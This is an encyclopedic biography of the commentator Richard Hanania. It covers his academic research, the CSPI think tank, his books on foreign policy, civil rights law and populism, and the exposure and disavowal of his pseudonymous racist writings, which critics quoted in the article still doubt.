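# Richard Hanania: career, books and writing on artificial intelligence

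## Legal training, academic research and the founding of CSPI

Richard Hanania (born 1985) is an American political scientist and commentator. He founded the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology (CSPI), a think tank, in 2020, and writes a widely read newsletter on Substack. He is known for his writing on civil rights law and diversity programs, which has influenced Republican policy-makers, and for his later criticism of Donald Trump and populism. He also writes about artificial intelligence, and has argued against the view that it has a good chance of killing everyone. In 2023 HuffPost revealed that he had written racist articles under a pseudonym between 2008 and the early 2010s. He has since disavowed them.

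### From law to political science

Hanania earned a BA in linguistics from the University of Colorado in 2009 and a JD from the University of Chicago in 2013. In a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, recorded soon after his first book came out in 2021, he said he had chosen law school without a plan. He had no research experience to show a good doctoral program, whereas law schools looked at grades and an entrance test. He liked Chicago's teaching in law and economics and being among people who cared about ideas, but around the start of his second year he decided he didn't want to work sixty-hour weeks at a corporate firm. He finished the degree anyway, which he attributed to the sunk cost fallacy.

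The turn was probably less abrupt than it sounds. Hanania's *Curriculum vitae* from about 2017 shows that his articles of 2012 and 2013 were already about humanitarian intervention, state building in Afghanistan and the legal norms on the use of force. He began a PhD in political science at UCLA in 2013 and specialized in international relations. He told Hsu that he wanted to know why war had become so much less common. As a student, he published on the Eisenhower administration and the taboo against nuclear weapons, and on the personalities of American legislators.

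Hanania received his PhD in 2018 and that fall started a research fellowship at Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies. He planned to spend two years there and then find a job as a professor, but he lost faith in the field. He thought its elaborate statistical methods had serious problems and the questions that scholars could answer with rigor were too narrow to matter. About a year into the fellowship, he opened a Twitter account and began writing reports and op-eds for Defense Priorities, a foreign-policy think tank. His pieces on American culture-war disputes drew more attention than his foreign-policy work. In 2022 he became a fellow of the Salem Center for Public Policy at the University of Texas at Austin. Queer Majority's contributor profile, *Hanania, Richard*, now lists that post among his past positions.

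### The dissertation

In his 2018 dissertation, *Moral Psychology and Support for the Use of Force*, Hanania asked why people support aggressive action abroad, and whether psychology explains their support better than national interest does. He argued against "folk realism", the view that ordinary Americans think about foreign policy much as realist scholars expect states to, in terms of security, wealth and power relative to rivals.

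His doubt came from the study of voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains nothing by working out which policy serves the country and can hold whatever opinion feels good. Hanania expected people to favor policies that met their need to think well of their own nation, which scholars of international relations call collective self-esteem.

Hanania and Robert Trager, a co-chair of his dissertation committee, ran four survey experiments in July 2016 on a representative sample of 2,715 Americans to test the two theories against each other. Respondents read a scenario whose details varied from person to person and said whether they would support force or another aggressive step.

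In one scenario, a dictator backed terrorists who had killed Americans. Hanania and Trager varied how many American soldiers a war would kill, from none to 1,000, and how many innocent foreign civilians, from 50 to 50,000. Support for war fell from 72% at the lowest civilian toll to 62% at the highest, but the number of American deaths made no discernible difference. In another scenario, a fictional country put five innocent American diplomats on trial. Support for force rose if its government also humiliated the prisoners at a rally and burned the American flag, and did not fall if the country had nuclear weapons.

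The remaining two experiments tested concerns about hypocrisy and sovereignty. Respondents were slightly more willing to help overthrow a murderous dictator who was a long-term ally than one who cooperated with the United States only out of self-interest. This fits a wish to avoid hypocrisy better than a wish to look reliable to allies. Respondents were less willing to send ships through the South China Sea after reading that America had no right to impose its will there, but reading that China threatened American power had no measurable effect.

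The pattern is consistent, but the effects are small. A thousandfold rise in civilian deaths changed support by ten points, and the two casualty figures together accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers. The American toll also went no higher than 1,000, far below the losses in Vietnam, so the experiment cannot show that the public would disregard losses on that scale. Flag-burning is also an awkward case, because anger at an insult looks more like wounded pride than moral concern. Hanania counts both as self-esteem, which makes his theory so broad that it is hard to disprove.

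Other chapters of the dissertation compared the left and the right. Conservatives were more willing to rescue Christians from Muslim persecutors than Muslims from Christian persecutors, but showed no racial bias. Liberals showed little or no religious bias, but were more willing to rescue black victims from white persecutors than white victims from black persecutors. Respondents' support for a humanitarian policy fell when Hanania told them it would also profit the United States, apparently because mixing money with saving lives made them uncomfortable. The last chapter examined the behavior of governments, using United Nations votes from six English-speaking democracies. Each country voted less in line with the rest of the world when conservatives were in power.

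### What think tanks think

Hanania next surveyed foreign-policy professionals, who might reason strategically even if the public does not. He worked with Max Abrahms, a political scientist at Northeastern University. Between October 2018 and January 2019, they e-mailed questions to 868 professors of international relations at American research universities and 823 foreign-policy staff at twenty leading think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation, Brookings and RAND, for *What Do Think Tanks Think* (Abrahms and Hanania, 2022). Each professor could earn up to $10 for answering, and each think-tank employee up to $30.

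The main measure was a score for "militant internationalism", the belief that the world is a place of conflict and the United States should stand ready to use force. Abrahms and Hanania took the questions from a 2014 study by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, which built on older surveys of opinion leaders. Separate scales measured isolationism and support for international cooperation.

Think-tank staff scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on militancy than professors did, a moderate gap. Professors lean further left, which explains part of the gap, but it was still 0.27 after Abrahms and Hanania adjusted for political ideology. The pattern was the same for questions about particular conflicts.

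| Position | Think-tank staff in favor | Professors in favor |
|---|---|---|
| The 2003 invasion of Iraq | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| The 2011 bombing of Libya | 42.5% | 25.2% |
| Funding Syrian rebels against Assad | 50.6% | 35.5% |
| Possible war with Iran | 35.6% | 13.7% |
| Sending ships through the South China Sea | 86.2% | 66.1% |
| Striking North Korea if it keeps its nuclear weapons | 13.7% | 4.6% |

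The think-tank staff were hawkish only in relative terms. Most opposed the Iraq war in hindsight, and most did not back a war with Iran. The two groups did not differ detectably on isolationism.

Abrahms and Hanania attribute the gap to self-selection, arguing that hawks care more about shaping policy and so seek jobs near power. On a scale from 1 to 5, think-tank staff rated the importance of their ideas influencing policy at 4.0 on average, and professors rated it at 2.8. Professors who had worked for the federal government scored more than half a standard deviation higher on militancy than those who had not. Among think-tank staff within 750 miles of Washington, those nearer to Capitol Hill were more hawkish, while distance made no difference among professors.

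Abrahms and Hanania found little support for the obvious rival explanation, expertise, whether because people who know more about foreign threats become hawks or because institutions near power hire hawks for their knowledge. Only 39% of the think-tank staff had a PhD, compared with 98% of the professors, and those with one were no more hawkish than those without. People who spoke Chinese or Russian, or called themselves experts on China or Russia, did not hold tougher views on that country. The Middle East was a partial exception, since self-described experts on the region were more likely to support war with Iran. Older think-tank staff were no more hawkish than younger ones, which counts against the idea that the job itself turns people into hawks.

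The gap is much better established than the self-selection explanation, which depends on a link between wanting influence and being hawkish. That link was weak (0.21 standard deviations) and not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Only 71 respondents had ever worked for the federal government, and time in government may have changed their views. If employers simply preferred hawks, the data would look nearly the same, and the study concedes that it cannot rule this out. An earlier version, *What Do Think Tanks Think* (2019), reported the same 0.47 gap, but its abstract does not mention self-selection and argues only that experts are more hawkish the closer they are to power.

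Hanania is an exception to the pattern, a critic of American intervention who left the university for think tanks because he wanted his work to be relevant to the real world.

### CSPI

Hanania is president of CSPI, a nonprofit. He says it launched in December 2020, just after the presidential election, but InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, lists a CSPI report from that November.

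The first idea was to do political psychology with less bias. Hanania told Hsu that a political psychology class he took at UCLA had covered some cognitive or moral defect of conservatives each week. He thought researchers had studied the right's flaws exhaustively, and that someone should study the left's flaws and those both sides share. He was more positive about UCLA in his dissertation acknowledgements, where he thanked the psychologist David Sears for a 2015 seminar that helped spark his interest in the field. He had already tried this even-handed approach in the chapter on religious and racial bias.

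CSPI's purpose soon widened. Influenced by the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneurs Patrick Collison and Peter Thiel, Hanania came to think that scientific and technological progress had slowed, partly because of identity politics. In its mission statement, CSPI blames short-sighted politicians, bloated bureaucracies and experts who exploit their credentials, and promises to support and fund research into why institutions fail. Hanania's example was the civil service examination, which he said government gave up because of disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral rule can count as discrimination if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A few examples are weak support for such a broad claim about progress. Hsu objected that progress may have slowed because earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and Hanania agreed that the question is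 very hard to settle.

Hanania started CSPI with money from "a few big donors" he already knew, who had urged him to go ahead, and more donors followed. He named none of them in the interview, and said raising the money was probably easier than getting an academic job. CSPI grants were his main income at the time because he did not yet put his newsletter behind a paywall.

CSPI's early work covered politics, science funding and COVID-19 policy. A November 2020 report used surveys to argue that cultural issues matter more than economic ones in American politics. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, it found that culture tended to motivate Trump's supporters more than economics did. Leif Rasmussen, a doctoral student in computer science at Northwestern University, traced the rise of "woke" language in grants from the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research.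 Hanania saw this as a sign that science had become politicized, but acknowledged that applicants may just be writing what they think they must. Philippe Lemoine, a CSPI research fellow, argued in a series of essays that governments had imposed COVID-19 restrictions without anything like a cost-benefit analysis. According to Hanania, the restrictions had huge costs, and any effect on the spread of the virus was hard to see in the data.

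CSPI also tried a different way of choosing experts. In *An Interview with Richard Hanania* (2021), published by the student newspaper The Daily Campus, he complained that pundits face no consequences for being wrong and that experts certify one another. He preferred prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In August 2022 CSPI and the Salem Center opened a forecasting tournament on Manifold Markets, a website where people make such trades with play money. The prize was a $25,000 Salem Center research fellowship for 2023–2024, with no requirement to teach or live in Texas. The organizers told applicants not to send CVs or letters of recommendation, according to the announcement reproduced in *Forecasting Newsletter August 2022* (2022). Applicants would instead trade on economic, social and political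 questions, and the organizers would interview the top five and pick one.

Each of the 999 players started with $1,000 in play money. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported the unofficial result. A trader known as zubbybadger, who had already made more than $150,000 on the betting site PredictIt, came first. A blogger named Robert, who said he had no experience with prediction markets, came second.

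*Mantic Monday 8/28/23* concluded that ordinary forecasting contests are better than the tournament at finding good forecasters. Everyone in the top twenty forecast well, and apart from luck they differed mostly in trading skill. They reacted to news within moments, sometimes with bots, and favored questions that would settle soon so that they could reinvest the winnings. Some considered betting against the leaders' positions, since copying a leader's bets would not put them ahead. The criticism seems right, and the format made the problem worse. Only the top five of 999 players would get an interview, which gave even cautious, accurate players a strong reason to gamble. The interview also brought back some of the subjective judgment that the tournament was meant to replace. In late August 2023 the organizers had not yet announced who would get the fellowship.

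Hanania still runs the think tank CSPI, which has its own subscription list. His newsletter's *About Me* page mentions CSPI in two sentences, after his books.

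## The arguments of the three books

Hanania's books are all about why governments and other large institutions make bad decisions. *Public Choice Theory and the Illusion of Grand Strategy* (2021) covers American foreign policy, *The Origins of Woke* (2023) covers civil rights law, and *Kakistocracy* (2026) covers populism. In the first two he argues that people in power respond mainly to incentives, and that ideas matter less than most writers suppose. In the third he defends elites, whom he had earlier spent much of his time attacking.

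### Public Choice Theory and the Illusion of Grand Strategy

Scholars of international relations often rely on the unitary actor model, which assumes that a state behaves like a single decision-maker with consistent aims. Such a state can have a grand strategy, a long-term plan that matches its military, economic and diplomatic means to its goals. Hanania thinks the United States has no grand strategy. When the book came out, he wrote that nobody believes the model literally but that scholars treat it as close enough to the truth to be useful, a view he rejects.

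*Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous entry in a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the book's replies to the usual defenses of the model. Some realists say nationalism unites citizens enough for a state to act as one. Hanania answers that armies still have to pay their soldiers, and that governments need tariffs and laws against nepotism because people put money and family before the nation. The realist Kenneth Waltz argued that competition eliminates states that fail to act as one. Hanania replies that there are too few states for such selection to work, and that conquest, which would eliminate them, has almost disappeared. Other scholars look for unity in the presidency, since presidents have more freedom to use force and sanctions than to set trade policy. Hanania responds that an election is never more than two years away, and a president who wants to help his party has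 little reason to plan beyond it.

Hanania's alternative comes from public choice theory, the study of politics on the assumption that officials, firms and voters pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. If a weapons program costs each taxpayer a few dollars and earns one company billions, the company has a strong reason to lobby for it, but for a taxpayer, the time spent reading about the program would be worth more than the money saved by stopping it. The company therefore usually wins.

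He thinks this problem is worse in foreign policy than in most other areas. Governments can keep the relevant facts secret, and officials leak the ones that suit them. Nobody can run an experiment to test whether American troops in East Asia deter North Korea or provoke it, which makes it hard to tell an expert from an advocate.

Weapons makers are the first of his concentrated interests. Lockheed Martin alone received $40.6 billion in government contracts in fiscal year 2018. Such companies fund think tanks and hire retired officers. About 80% of the three- and four-star generals who retired between 2004 and 2008 became consultants or executives in the defense industry, up from about 50% a decade earlier, according to newspaper figures in excerpts from the book on Econlib, an economics website. The second interest is the national security establishment (the military, the intelligence agencies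 and the officials around them), which controls information and can put public pressure on a president. While Obama was deciding what to do in Afghanistan, his generals told the press how many troops they needed. The third is foreign governments, which gain protection, weapons and aid. Some of them pay for research in Washington. The United Arab Emirates has given money to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Qatar to Brookings.

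Hanania thinks most other businesses have little say over war, because they cannot predict how an intervention will affect their profits, but that they have more influence over trade. American companies wanted to do business with China, so Washington helped the country grow richer, then treated its military power as a threat. Hanania calls this "build, then balance" and takes it as a sign that nobody was directing policy as a whole. But a government that hoped trade would make China friendlier and later changed its mind would have acted in much the same way.

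His simplest evidence is a map of where American soldiers are stationed. In September 2019 the United States had about 200,000 soldiers abroad outside war zones, and over 80% of them were in Japan, Germany, South Korea, Italy and the United Kingdom. Four of those five countries were also in the top five in 1951, during the Korean War. Hanania finds it very unlikely that the most important places of the early 1950s were still the most important in 2019. Readers of the excerpts on Econlib replied that America's main rivals, Russia and China, are where they were seventy years ago, and that moving bases is expensive. Both replies seem right, so although the map does show inertia, some of it is sensible.

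His most detailed case is sanctions, in a chapter that grew out of a report for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *Ineffective, Immoral, Politically Convenient* (Hanania 2020) began with Syria. In August 2011 Obama announced that Bashar al-Assad must go, froze the regime's assets and banned Americans from importing Syrian oil or investing in the country. The European Union, which bought 95% of Syria's oil exports, banned imports of Syrian oil a month later. Syria's GDP fell by 75% between 2010 and 2015, and Assad was still in power when the book came out. Sanctions usually exempt food and medicine, but banks and suppliers stayed away for fear of American fines, and a large public hospital in Damascus struggled to import basic supplies.

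In the chapter, which *Hanania Highlights, III* excerpts at length, Hanania argues that each theory of how economic pressure removes a dictator fails at some step. Citizens may hate the government, but each would take a great risk by rebelling and would benefit from a revolution without joining it. People close to the ruler profit from the system. A regime short of money will cut almost anything else before it stops paying its security forces. If the aim were to bargain, American officials would tell the target what it had to do to get the sanctions lifted, but they have often refused to talk to it at all.

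For a president, however, sanctions make sense. He faces pressure at home to do something about an atrocity, and a failed war can ruin his presidency. Sanctions look like a moderate response, and the people they kill die out of sight, from poor food and health care. Hanania proposed restricting sanctions to symbolic targets, so that politicians could still take credit without harming civilians.

The humanitarian argument is strong, but some of the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Hanania acknowledges that the war caused much of Syria's decline. For Venezuela, he cites a fall in GDP per person from $9,090 in 2016 to a projected $2,550 in 2019, but the Trump administration's sanctions began in 2017, and its ban on Venezuelan oil came only in January 2019. A 2015 study of 67 countries, which he also cites, is a better guide. It estimated that American sanctions reduced GDP by about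 1% a year and UN sanctions by 2.2%. A rebel offensive overthrew Assad in December 2024. This does not show that sanctions brought him down, but Syria is no longer the clear example of failed sanctions that it was in 2021.

The case is also a poor fit for the book's subtitle, *How Generals, Weapons Manufacturers, and Foreign Governments Shape American Foreign Policy*. Israel and Saudi Arabia have promoted pressure on Iran, but mostly the three groups just have no reason to oppose sanctions. The sanctions come from a president who wants to look active. Hanania's account of the Iraq war is similar. He writes that Bush was angry, sensed that a wider war would be good politics, and had appointed people who already had a target in mind. In May 2003 Bush abandoned the plan for a quick handover to an Iraqi government after one private meeting with Paul Bremer, who was to run the occupation.

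All this is good evidence that there was no grand strategy, but weaker evidence that lobbying drove policy. One Econlib reader suspected that the United States would intervene just as irrationally without interest groups, because voters like politicians who seem strong. Hanania himself, in a survey with Abrahms, attributed the hawkishness of think tanks to who chooses to work there, which also gives money a smaller role than his book does.

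It is also unclear what would count against the theory. Obama lifted sanctions on Iran in the 2015 nuclear deal in return for limits on its nuclear program, with no obvious political benefit. *Your Book Review* calls the deal the exception that proves the rule, because it came late in Obama's second term and Trump cancelled it. If both the deal and its cancellation support the theory, few events could refute it.

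Hanania ends by proposing reforms to change incentives. He would limit retired officers' freedom to work for Pentagon contractors, make think tanks disclose their donors, and prosecute senior officials who leak secrets. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the book warmly. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* was also favorable, although its reviewer, who works for Boeing, thought Hanania should have discussed what anti-war and human rights groups could do.

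### The Origins of Woke

The second book is about the belief that discrimination causes the disparities between groups, and the suspicion of any objective standard that reveals them, an outlook Hanania had already described to Hsu. The activist Christopher Rufo, whose own book came out the same year, traces this outlook to 1960s radicals who took jobs in universities and trained the people who now run other institutions. Hanania argues that the government required much of what people now call woke before it had a name, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for its origins in the history of ideas, as Rufo does.

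Hanania's argument starts with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by private employers and in federally funded programs. Its supporters denied that it would lead to quotas, and the law allowed professionally developed ability tests unless employers designed or used them to discriminate. Hanania argues that judges and officials then changed the law's meaning without voters' consent.

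The most important change was the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). If one racial group does better than another on a hiring test, the employer must show "business necessity", meaning that the test predicts job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Groups differ on average in education, income and experience, so almost any requirement can create a disparity. Hanania concludes that everything is illegal and the government decides which violations to pursue.

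That is an exaggeration. Disparate impact makes tests riskier and more expensive, but employers still use them. Robert VerBruggen of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *Reviewed* that more than half of employers in a recent survey used some kind of test before hiring.

Affirmative action placed conflicting legal demands on companies. Executive Order 11246, which Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965, required federal contractors to practice it, and the Supreme Court later upheld a private hiring quota that grew out of those requirements. But open racial preferences were still legally risky, so employers had to raise their minority numbers without appearing to favor anyone. In *Book Review* (2024), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says the Federal Aviation Administration did this by replacing a skills test for air traffic controllers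 with a questionnaire about applicants' lives and awarding points for answers it thought black applicants would give.

Harassment law developed in a similar way. If coworkers bully women or minorities out of a company, that is a form of discrimination, so the law also forbids a "hostile work environment". Any joke, flirtation or political remark might contribute to one, which gives employers a reason to police them all. Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education, led colleges to expand women's sports and to judge sexual assault complaints themselves.

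Personnel departments turned these rules into office culture. A company cannot know exactly what the law requires, so its safest course is to seem at least as committed to diversity as its competitors. Its competitors reason the same way, so the standard keeps rising. This part of the argument is well supported. In *The Cultural Contradictions of the Anti-Woke*, the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi cites research by fellow sociologist Frank Dobbin, who found that much of today's diversity work came from personnel departments trying to comply with vague federal standards, not from activist scholars.

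Hanania's argument is much weaker when it moves from offices to the wider culture. He suggests that managers' fear of lawsuits strengthened the New York Times employees who campaigned against their opinion editor in 2020, after the paper ran Senator Tom Cotton's call to send troops against rioters. This is a guess about what the managers were thinking. He also argues that official categories such as "Asian American or Pacific Islander" changed how Americans see themselves. Alexander replied that his Asian friends call themselves Asian, and that Asian student groups at Harvard, Yale and Princeton leave Pacific Islanders out of their names.

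Timing is a bigger problem for Hanania's argument. Alexander asked why laws from 1964 and 1991 would produce a cultural upheaval between 2010 and 2015. Hanania suggests that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 encouraged interest in political correctness in the 1990s, but Alexander says the debate opened with *The Closing of the American Mind*, which was published in 1987. Transgender people became central to the new politics before federal civil rights law covered them. And if activist judges and officials rewrote the 1964 act, activism must have come first. Al-Gharbi points to a similar wave in the 1920s and early 1930s, before either law. He thinks these waves come when too many people compete for elite jobs while ordinary people are also struggling.

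Hanania's thesis holds up in a more modest form, in which the law can explain why employers gave way to activists but not where the activists came from. VerBruggen had expected student radicals to get a rude awakening when they found jobs, and he credits the book with helping to explain why they did not. Quillette's *Civil Rights and Wrongs* (2023) also welcomed the book but found its focus on power incomplete.

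Alexander also checked one of the book's anecdotes, about a black worker who won $137 million from Tesla over racial abuse, an award the judge cut to $15 million. Hanania mentioned slurs and graffiti and repeated Tesla's statement that the slurs were friendly. Alexander found a report of threats and racist drawings, with testimony from two dozen former workers. One bad example is a reason to be careful with the book's other stories, but it does not discredit the legal history, which VerBruggen found thorough.

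VerBruggen called the book "mostly sober" and liked its aim of returning to Congress's original compromises. In The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper called it a "Trojan horse for white supremacy" and argued that it rests on an assumption that black people and women are less capable than white men.

The legal argument does not need that assumption. Someone who believes that all groups have equal ability could still think disparate impact is vague, costly and far from what Congress voted for in 1964. But the book leaves a gap where Harper sees the assumption. Whether these rules are worth their cost depends on how much discrimination remains and why groups still fare so differently, and on this question Alexander found only Hanania's brief claim that a free market punishes companies that discriminate. Alexander also read a 2024 essay by Hanania as hinting that races probably differ genetically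 in intelligence, but that saying so is bad politics. If that reading is right, Harper has a point about Hanania's beliefs, but the case against the law should still be judged on its merits.

### The reforms and the second Trump administration

Hanania advised Republicans to stop fighting a cultural battle they could not win and use the legal powers they already had. Voters had rejected affirmative action eight of the nine times it was on the ballot. Reagan had wanted to end it, but other Republicans talked him out of it because they were afraid of being called racist. Hanania thought this fear would no longer deter Republicans, since Democrats now called them racist anyway.

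A president could revoke Executive Order 11246, rewrite the Title IX rules, and scale back disparate impact within the government and in programs it funds. The courts could end affirmative action in contracting and give speech more protection from harassment law. Disparate impact is harder to remove from private employment, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Hanania argues that the act only specifies who must prove what and does not require the doctrine, a reading that VerBruggen dismissed as "too clever by at least half". Hanania also suggests that the Supreme Court declare disparate impact unconstitutional because it pushes employers to think about race.

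Trump carried out the central proposal on January 21, 2025, his second day back in office, by revoking Executive Order 11246. Alexander had imagined that date in his review. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot repeal the 1991 act, so workers can still sue private employers under it.

The evidence that the book influenced these decisions is good but circumstantial. Al-Gharbi writes that people close to Trump, including JD Vance and Vivek Ramaswamy, listened to Hanania, and that his arguments played an important role in the administration's civil rights policy. Ramaswamy and David Sacks, who became a White House adviser, had endorsed the book. Hanania also contributed to the diversity program proposals in Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, and Vox called him "the man whose tweets helped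 kill DEI". But conservatives had wanted to end affirmative action since Reagan's time, and although the book probably helped make an obscure order a top priority, none of this evidence shows that a particular official acted because of it.

The administration did not adopt the principle behind the reforms. Al-Gharbi notes that it has used disparate-impact arguments to complain that universities employ too few white men, and has pressed them to recruit more conservatives. Hanania has criticized this right-wing version of diversity policy. Al-Gharbi thinks this leaves Hanania without a party, because Democrats want to keep the rules for the groups they favor.

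### Kakistocracy

In his third book, Hanania argues that populism leads to kakistocracy, or rule by the worst people. He thinks populism tends to empower corrupt and incompetent leaders because it sets ordinary people against elites and distrusts expertise and established institutions. Credentials, professional reputations and institutional norms are imperfect filters, but they keep some unfit people out of office. A movement that regards all of them as tricks elites use to protect themselves has little left to stop a corrupt or incompetent candidate who says what its supporters want to hear.

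In a 2025 interview with Vox, for example, Hanania said that merit did not explain nominations in Trump's second administration such as those of Kash Patel for the FBI and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for the health department. *Richard Hanania* (Sankey, 2026), a podcast episode about the book, discusses not only Trump but also Australia's populist surge and the backlash against skilled immigration, and why Hanania considers Western elites underrated.

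Bad appointments by one president cannot establish a general law about populism. Establishing one would require comparing many populist governments with others that faced similar conditions. Voters often turn to outsiders after established parties have failed, and that earlier failure may be partly to blame for what follows.

Hanania's first book also poses a problem for the argument of his third. The officials who took the United States into Iraq had the experience and connections that populists lack, and by his account they gave little thought to what would happen next. He could reply that populists make terrible mistakes more often than elites do, and that established institutions are better at correcting errors. But Iraq is a poor example of correction, because the people responsible for the war "all got nice jobs afterwards anyway", as Hanania complained in 2021.

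## The newsletter, the podcast and the dispute over past writing

Hanania published the thesis of *The Origins of Woke* two years before the book came out, in "Woke Institutions is Just Civil Rights Law", a June 2021 essay on his Substack newsletter. The newsletter probably did more than the think tank or his academic articles to make him a public figure, and it also made him worth investigating.

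### The newsletter and the podcast

The first essay to attract attention was "Why is Everything Liberal?", from April 2021, which argued that institutions lean left because liberals care more about politics than conservatives do. Hanania called it "very dated" in Raskin's *Interview with Richard Hanania* but said it was still his most-read article. In spring 2026, the home page of *Richard Hanania's Newsletter* listed it among his six most popular.

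| Essay | Published | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is Everything Liberal? | April 2021 | 369 | 458 |
| Woke Institutions is Just Civil Rights Law | June 2021 | 227 | 231 |
| Women's Tears Win in the Marketplace of Ideas | February 2022 | 466 | 232 |
| Hitler, Demi Moore, and Other "Pedophiles" | January 2023 | 289 | 268 |
| Yes, Sydney Sweeney's Boobs Are Anti-Woke | March 2024 | 534 | 155 |
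| The Based Ritual | April 2025 | 651 | 204 |

Likes are a poor measure of readership, since the most-read essay has only the fourth-highest number of likes. Hanania told Raskin that the piece on Sweeney, an actress, became "a cultural phenomenon" and got him mentioned on her Wikipedia page. He thinks posts spread when they express something people already half know. He also thinks too many writers tell conservatives what they want to hear and too few challenge their own side. He tries to work on at least one article a day.

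Hanania has published a podcast, *The Hanania Show*, since 2023. Its Play Podcasts directory page lists 136 episodes, 51 of them from 2025. He also records interviews for CSPI and discusses novels with the writer Rob Henderson on a separate podcast. His guests have included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Bryan Caplan and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whom he interviewed for CSPI in November 2026. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had appeared at least three times by August 2023, according to *Hanania's defense* (Katz, 2023).

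Some of these people were also early supporters. Hanania told Raskin that he had admired Caplan, Pinker, Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias fifteen years earlier, and would rethink his life if they hated him. JD Vance called him a "friend" and a "really interesting thinker" in 2021, and Tucker Carlson had him on his Fox News show twice. Cowen endorsed *Kakistocracy* as well as the first book. In November 2026 he hosted Hanania on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (*Richard Hanania on Conrad's Nostromo, Latin American Crime, and Populism*, 2026). Hanania wrote in *Debating Destiny in DC on December 9* (Hanania 2026) that few things he had done made him prouder.

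Hanania had not named CSPI's donors, but Katz identified two of them as the internet entrepreneur Andrew Conru and the Mercatus Center, the free-market research center at George Mason University with which Cowen and Caplan are affiliated. Katz also reported that CSPI paid Hanania at least $297,500 over 2021 and 2022.

### The Richard Hoste articles

On August 4, 2023, the month before *The Origins of Woke* came out, the HuffPost reporter Christopher Mathias revealed that Hanania had written for white supremacist websites under the pseudonym "Richard Hoste" between 2008 and the early 2010s.

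Mathias relied on leaked data. In 2012 hackers stole the details of more than 17.5 million users of Disqus, a service that runs comment sections for other websites. The data showed that someone had used three of Hanania's e-mail addresses to create usernames on white supremacist sites, according to HuffPost passages quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Quincy Institute Contributor's Racist Rantings Unmasked*. *On Data Breaches & Privacy Harms* (2023) quotes HuffPost passages explaining that Hoste's account had a unique password that also opened other Disqus accounts. Comments from those accounts appeared on AlternativeRight.com, a site founded by the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A second leak connected one of the e-mail addresses to a message board for law students. Hoste had also registered a blog to an address in Hanania's hometown. Hanania soon confirmed that he was Hoste.

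Besides Spencer's site, Hoste wrote for Counter-Currents, VDare, the Occidental Observer and Taki's Magazine. He claimed that races differ in inherited ability, with whites and Asians at the top and black people at the bottom, and that Hispanics were not intelligent enough to be productive in a rich country. In 2010 he proposed forcibly sterilizing everyone with an IQ below 90, arguing that the same principle allows the state to imprison criminals. He had earlier put the average IQ of black people at 85, so by his figures the policy would have covered most of them.

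Hoste also opposed interracial relationships and called white nationalism "the only hope". According to Serwer's *The Young Conservatives Trying to Make Eugenics Respectable Again* (2023), he wanted to deport every non-white migrant who had come from Latin America since 1965. He thought it was bad for large numbers of women to take part in politics. In an article on Haiti, he argued that black people could not govern themselves, drawing on a speech by William Pierce, a neo-Nazi whose novel *The Turner Diaries* celebrates a race war.

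### The disavowal

Hanania responded with a Substack post called "Why I Used to Suck, and (Hopefully) No Longer Do". Quillette republished it on August 7 as *My Journey Out of Extremism* (Hanania 2023). He admitted that his posts had encouraged racism and misogyny and called many of his old beliefs "repulsive".

Hanania explained that he had wanted to be the opposite of the liberals he disliked, so if they denied that heredity mattered, he became a caricature of a genetic determinist. He also said that around 2008 he had few friends, little romantic success and no real career prospects, and decided that he was superior to everyone else. Writing anonymously, he said, made it easy to become more extreme because nothing he wrote affected his ordinary life.

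He said he now believed in classical liberalism, the tradition of individual rights, free markets and limited government, mainly because the alternatives had failed. Caplan and the immigration researcher Alex Nowrasteh had persuaded him that people benefit from trading with one another even if groups differ in ability. He wrote that if immigrants might commit crimes, the answer is to fight crime directly rather than discriminate against people because of group averages. He denied HuffPost's charge that he was obsessed with "race science", and said the causes of racial disparities ultimately don't matter.

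Hanania described the articles as the work of his early twenties, but the episode lasted longer than that suggests. He turned 25 in the year of the sterilization article. He told Vox in March 2025 that he had sincerely held these views, had been looking for people as angry as he was, and had grown out of it by about 2012 or 2013, in his late twenties. By then he was also publishing under his own name. *Editor's Notes*, a July 2026 column in the liberal magazine Liberal Currents, points out that The Atlantic ran an article by him in 2012, when he had at best only recently stopped writing for VDare.

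He also spent much of the essay attacking Mathias, whom he called an antifa supporter trying to ruin his career. Mathias had asked on Twitter whether five institutions would cut ties with Hanania: HarperCollins, Substack, Stanford, the University of Texas and the University of Austin, a new private college where Hanania lectured. Hanania predicted that the campaign would fail.

He was mostly right. HarperCollins published the book, Stanford defended its invitation to speak, and Substack executives were still promoting his work after the story broke. But by August 10, the University of Texas had removed his listing as a visiting scholar from the Salem Center's website. Its business school did not respond to questions for The Austin Chronicle's *New Report Reveals UT Austin Scholar Wrote for White Supremacist Publications* (2023). The fellowship was apparently about to expire anyway, according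 to The UnPopulist's *Racism Is Not a Sin on the American Right, Wokeism Is*.

### Doubts about the change

Hanania's critics focused more on what he was writing under his own name. Serwer accepted that people with extreme views can change, but saw little evidence that Hanania had. Jamelle Bouie wrote in the New York Times that Hanania was still making explicitly racist arguments. Cheney-Rice (2023), in *Our Journey Into Extremism*, noted that the essay in Quillette did not include the words "I'm sorry".

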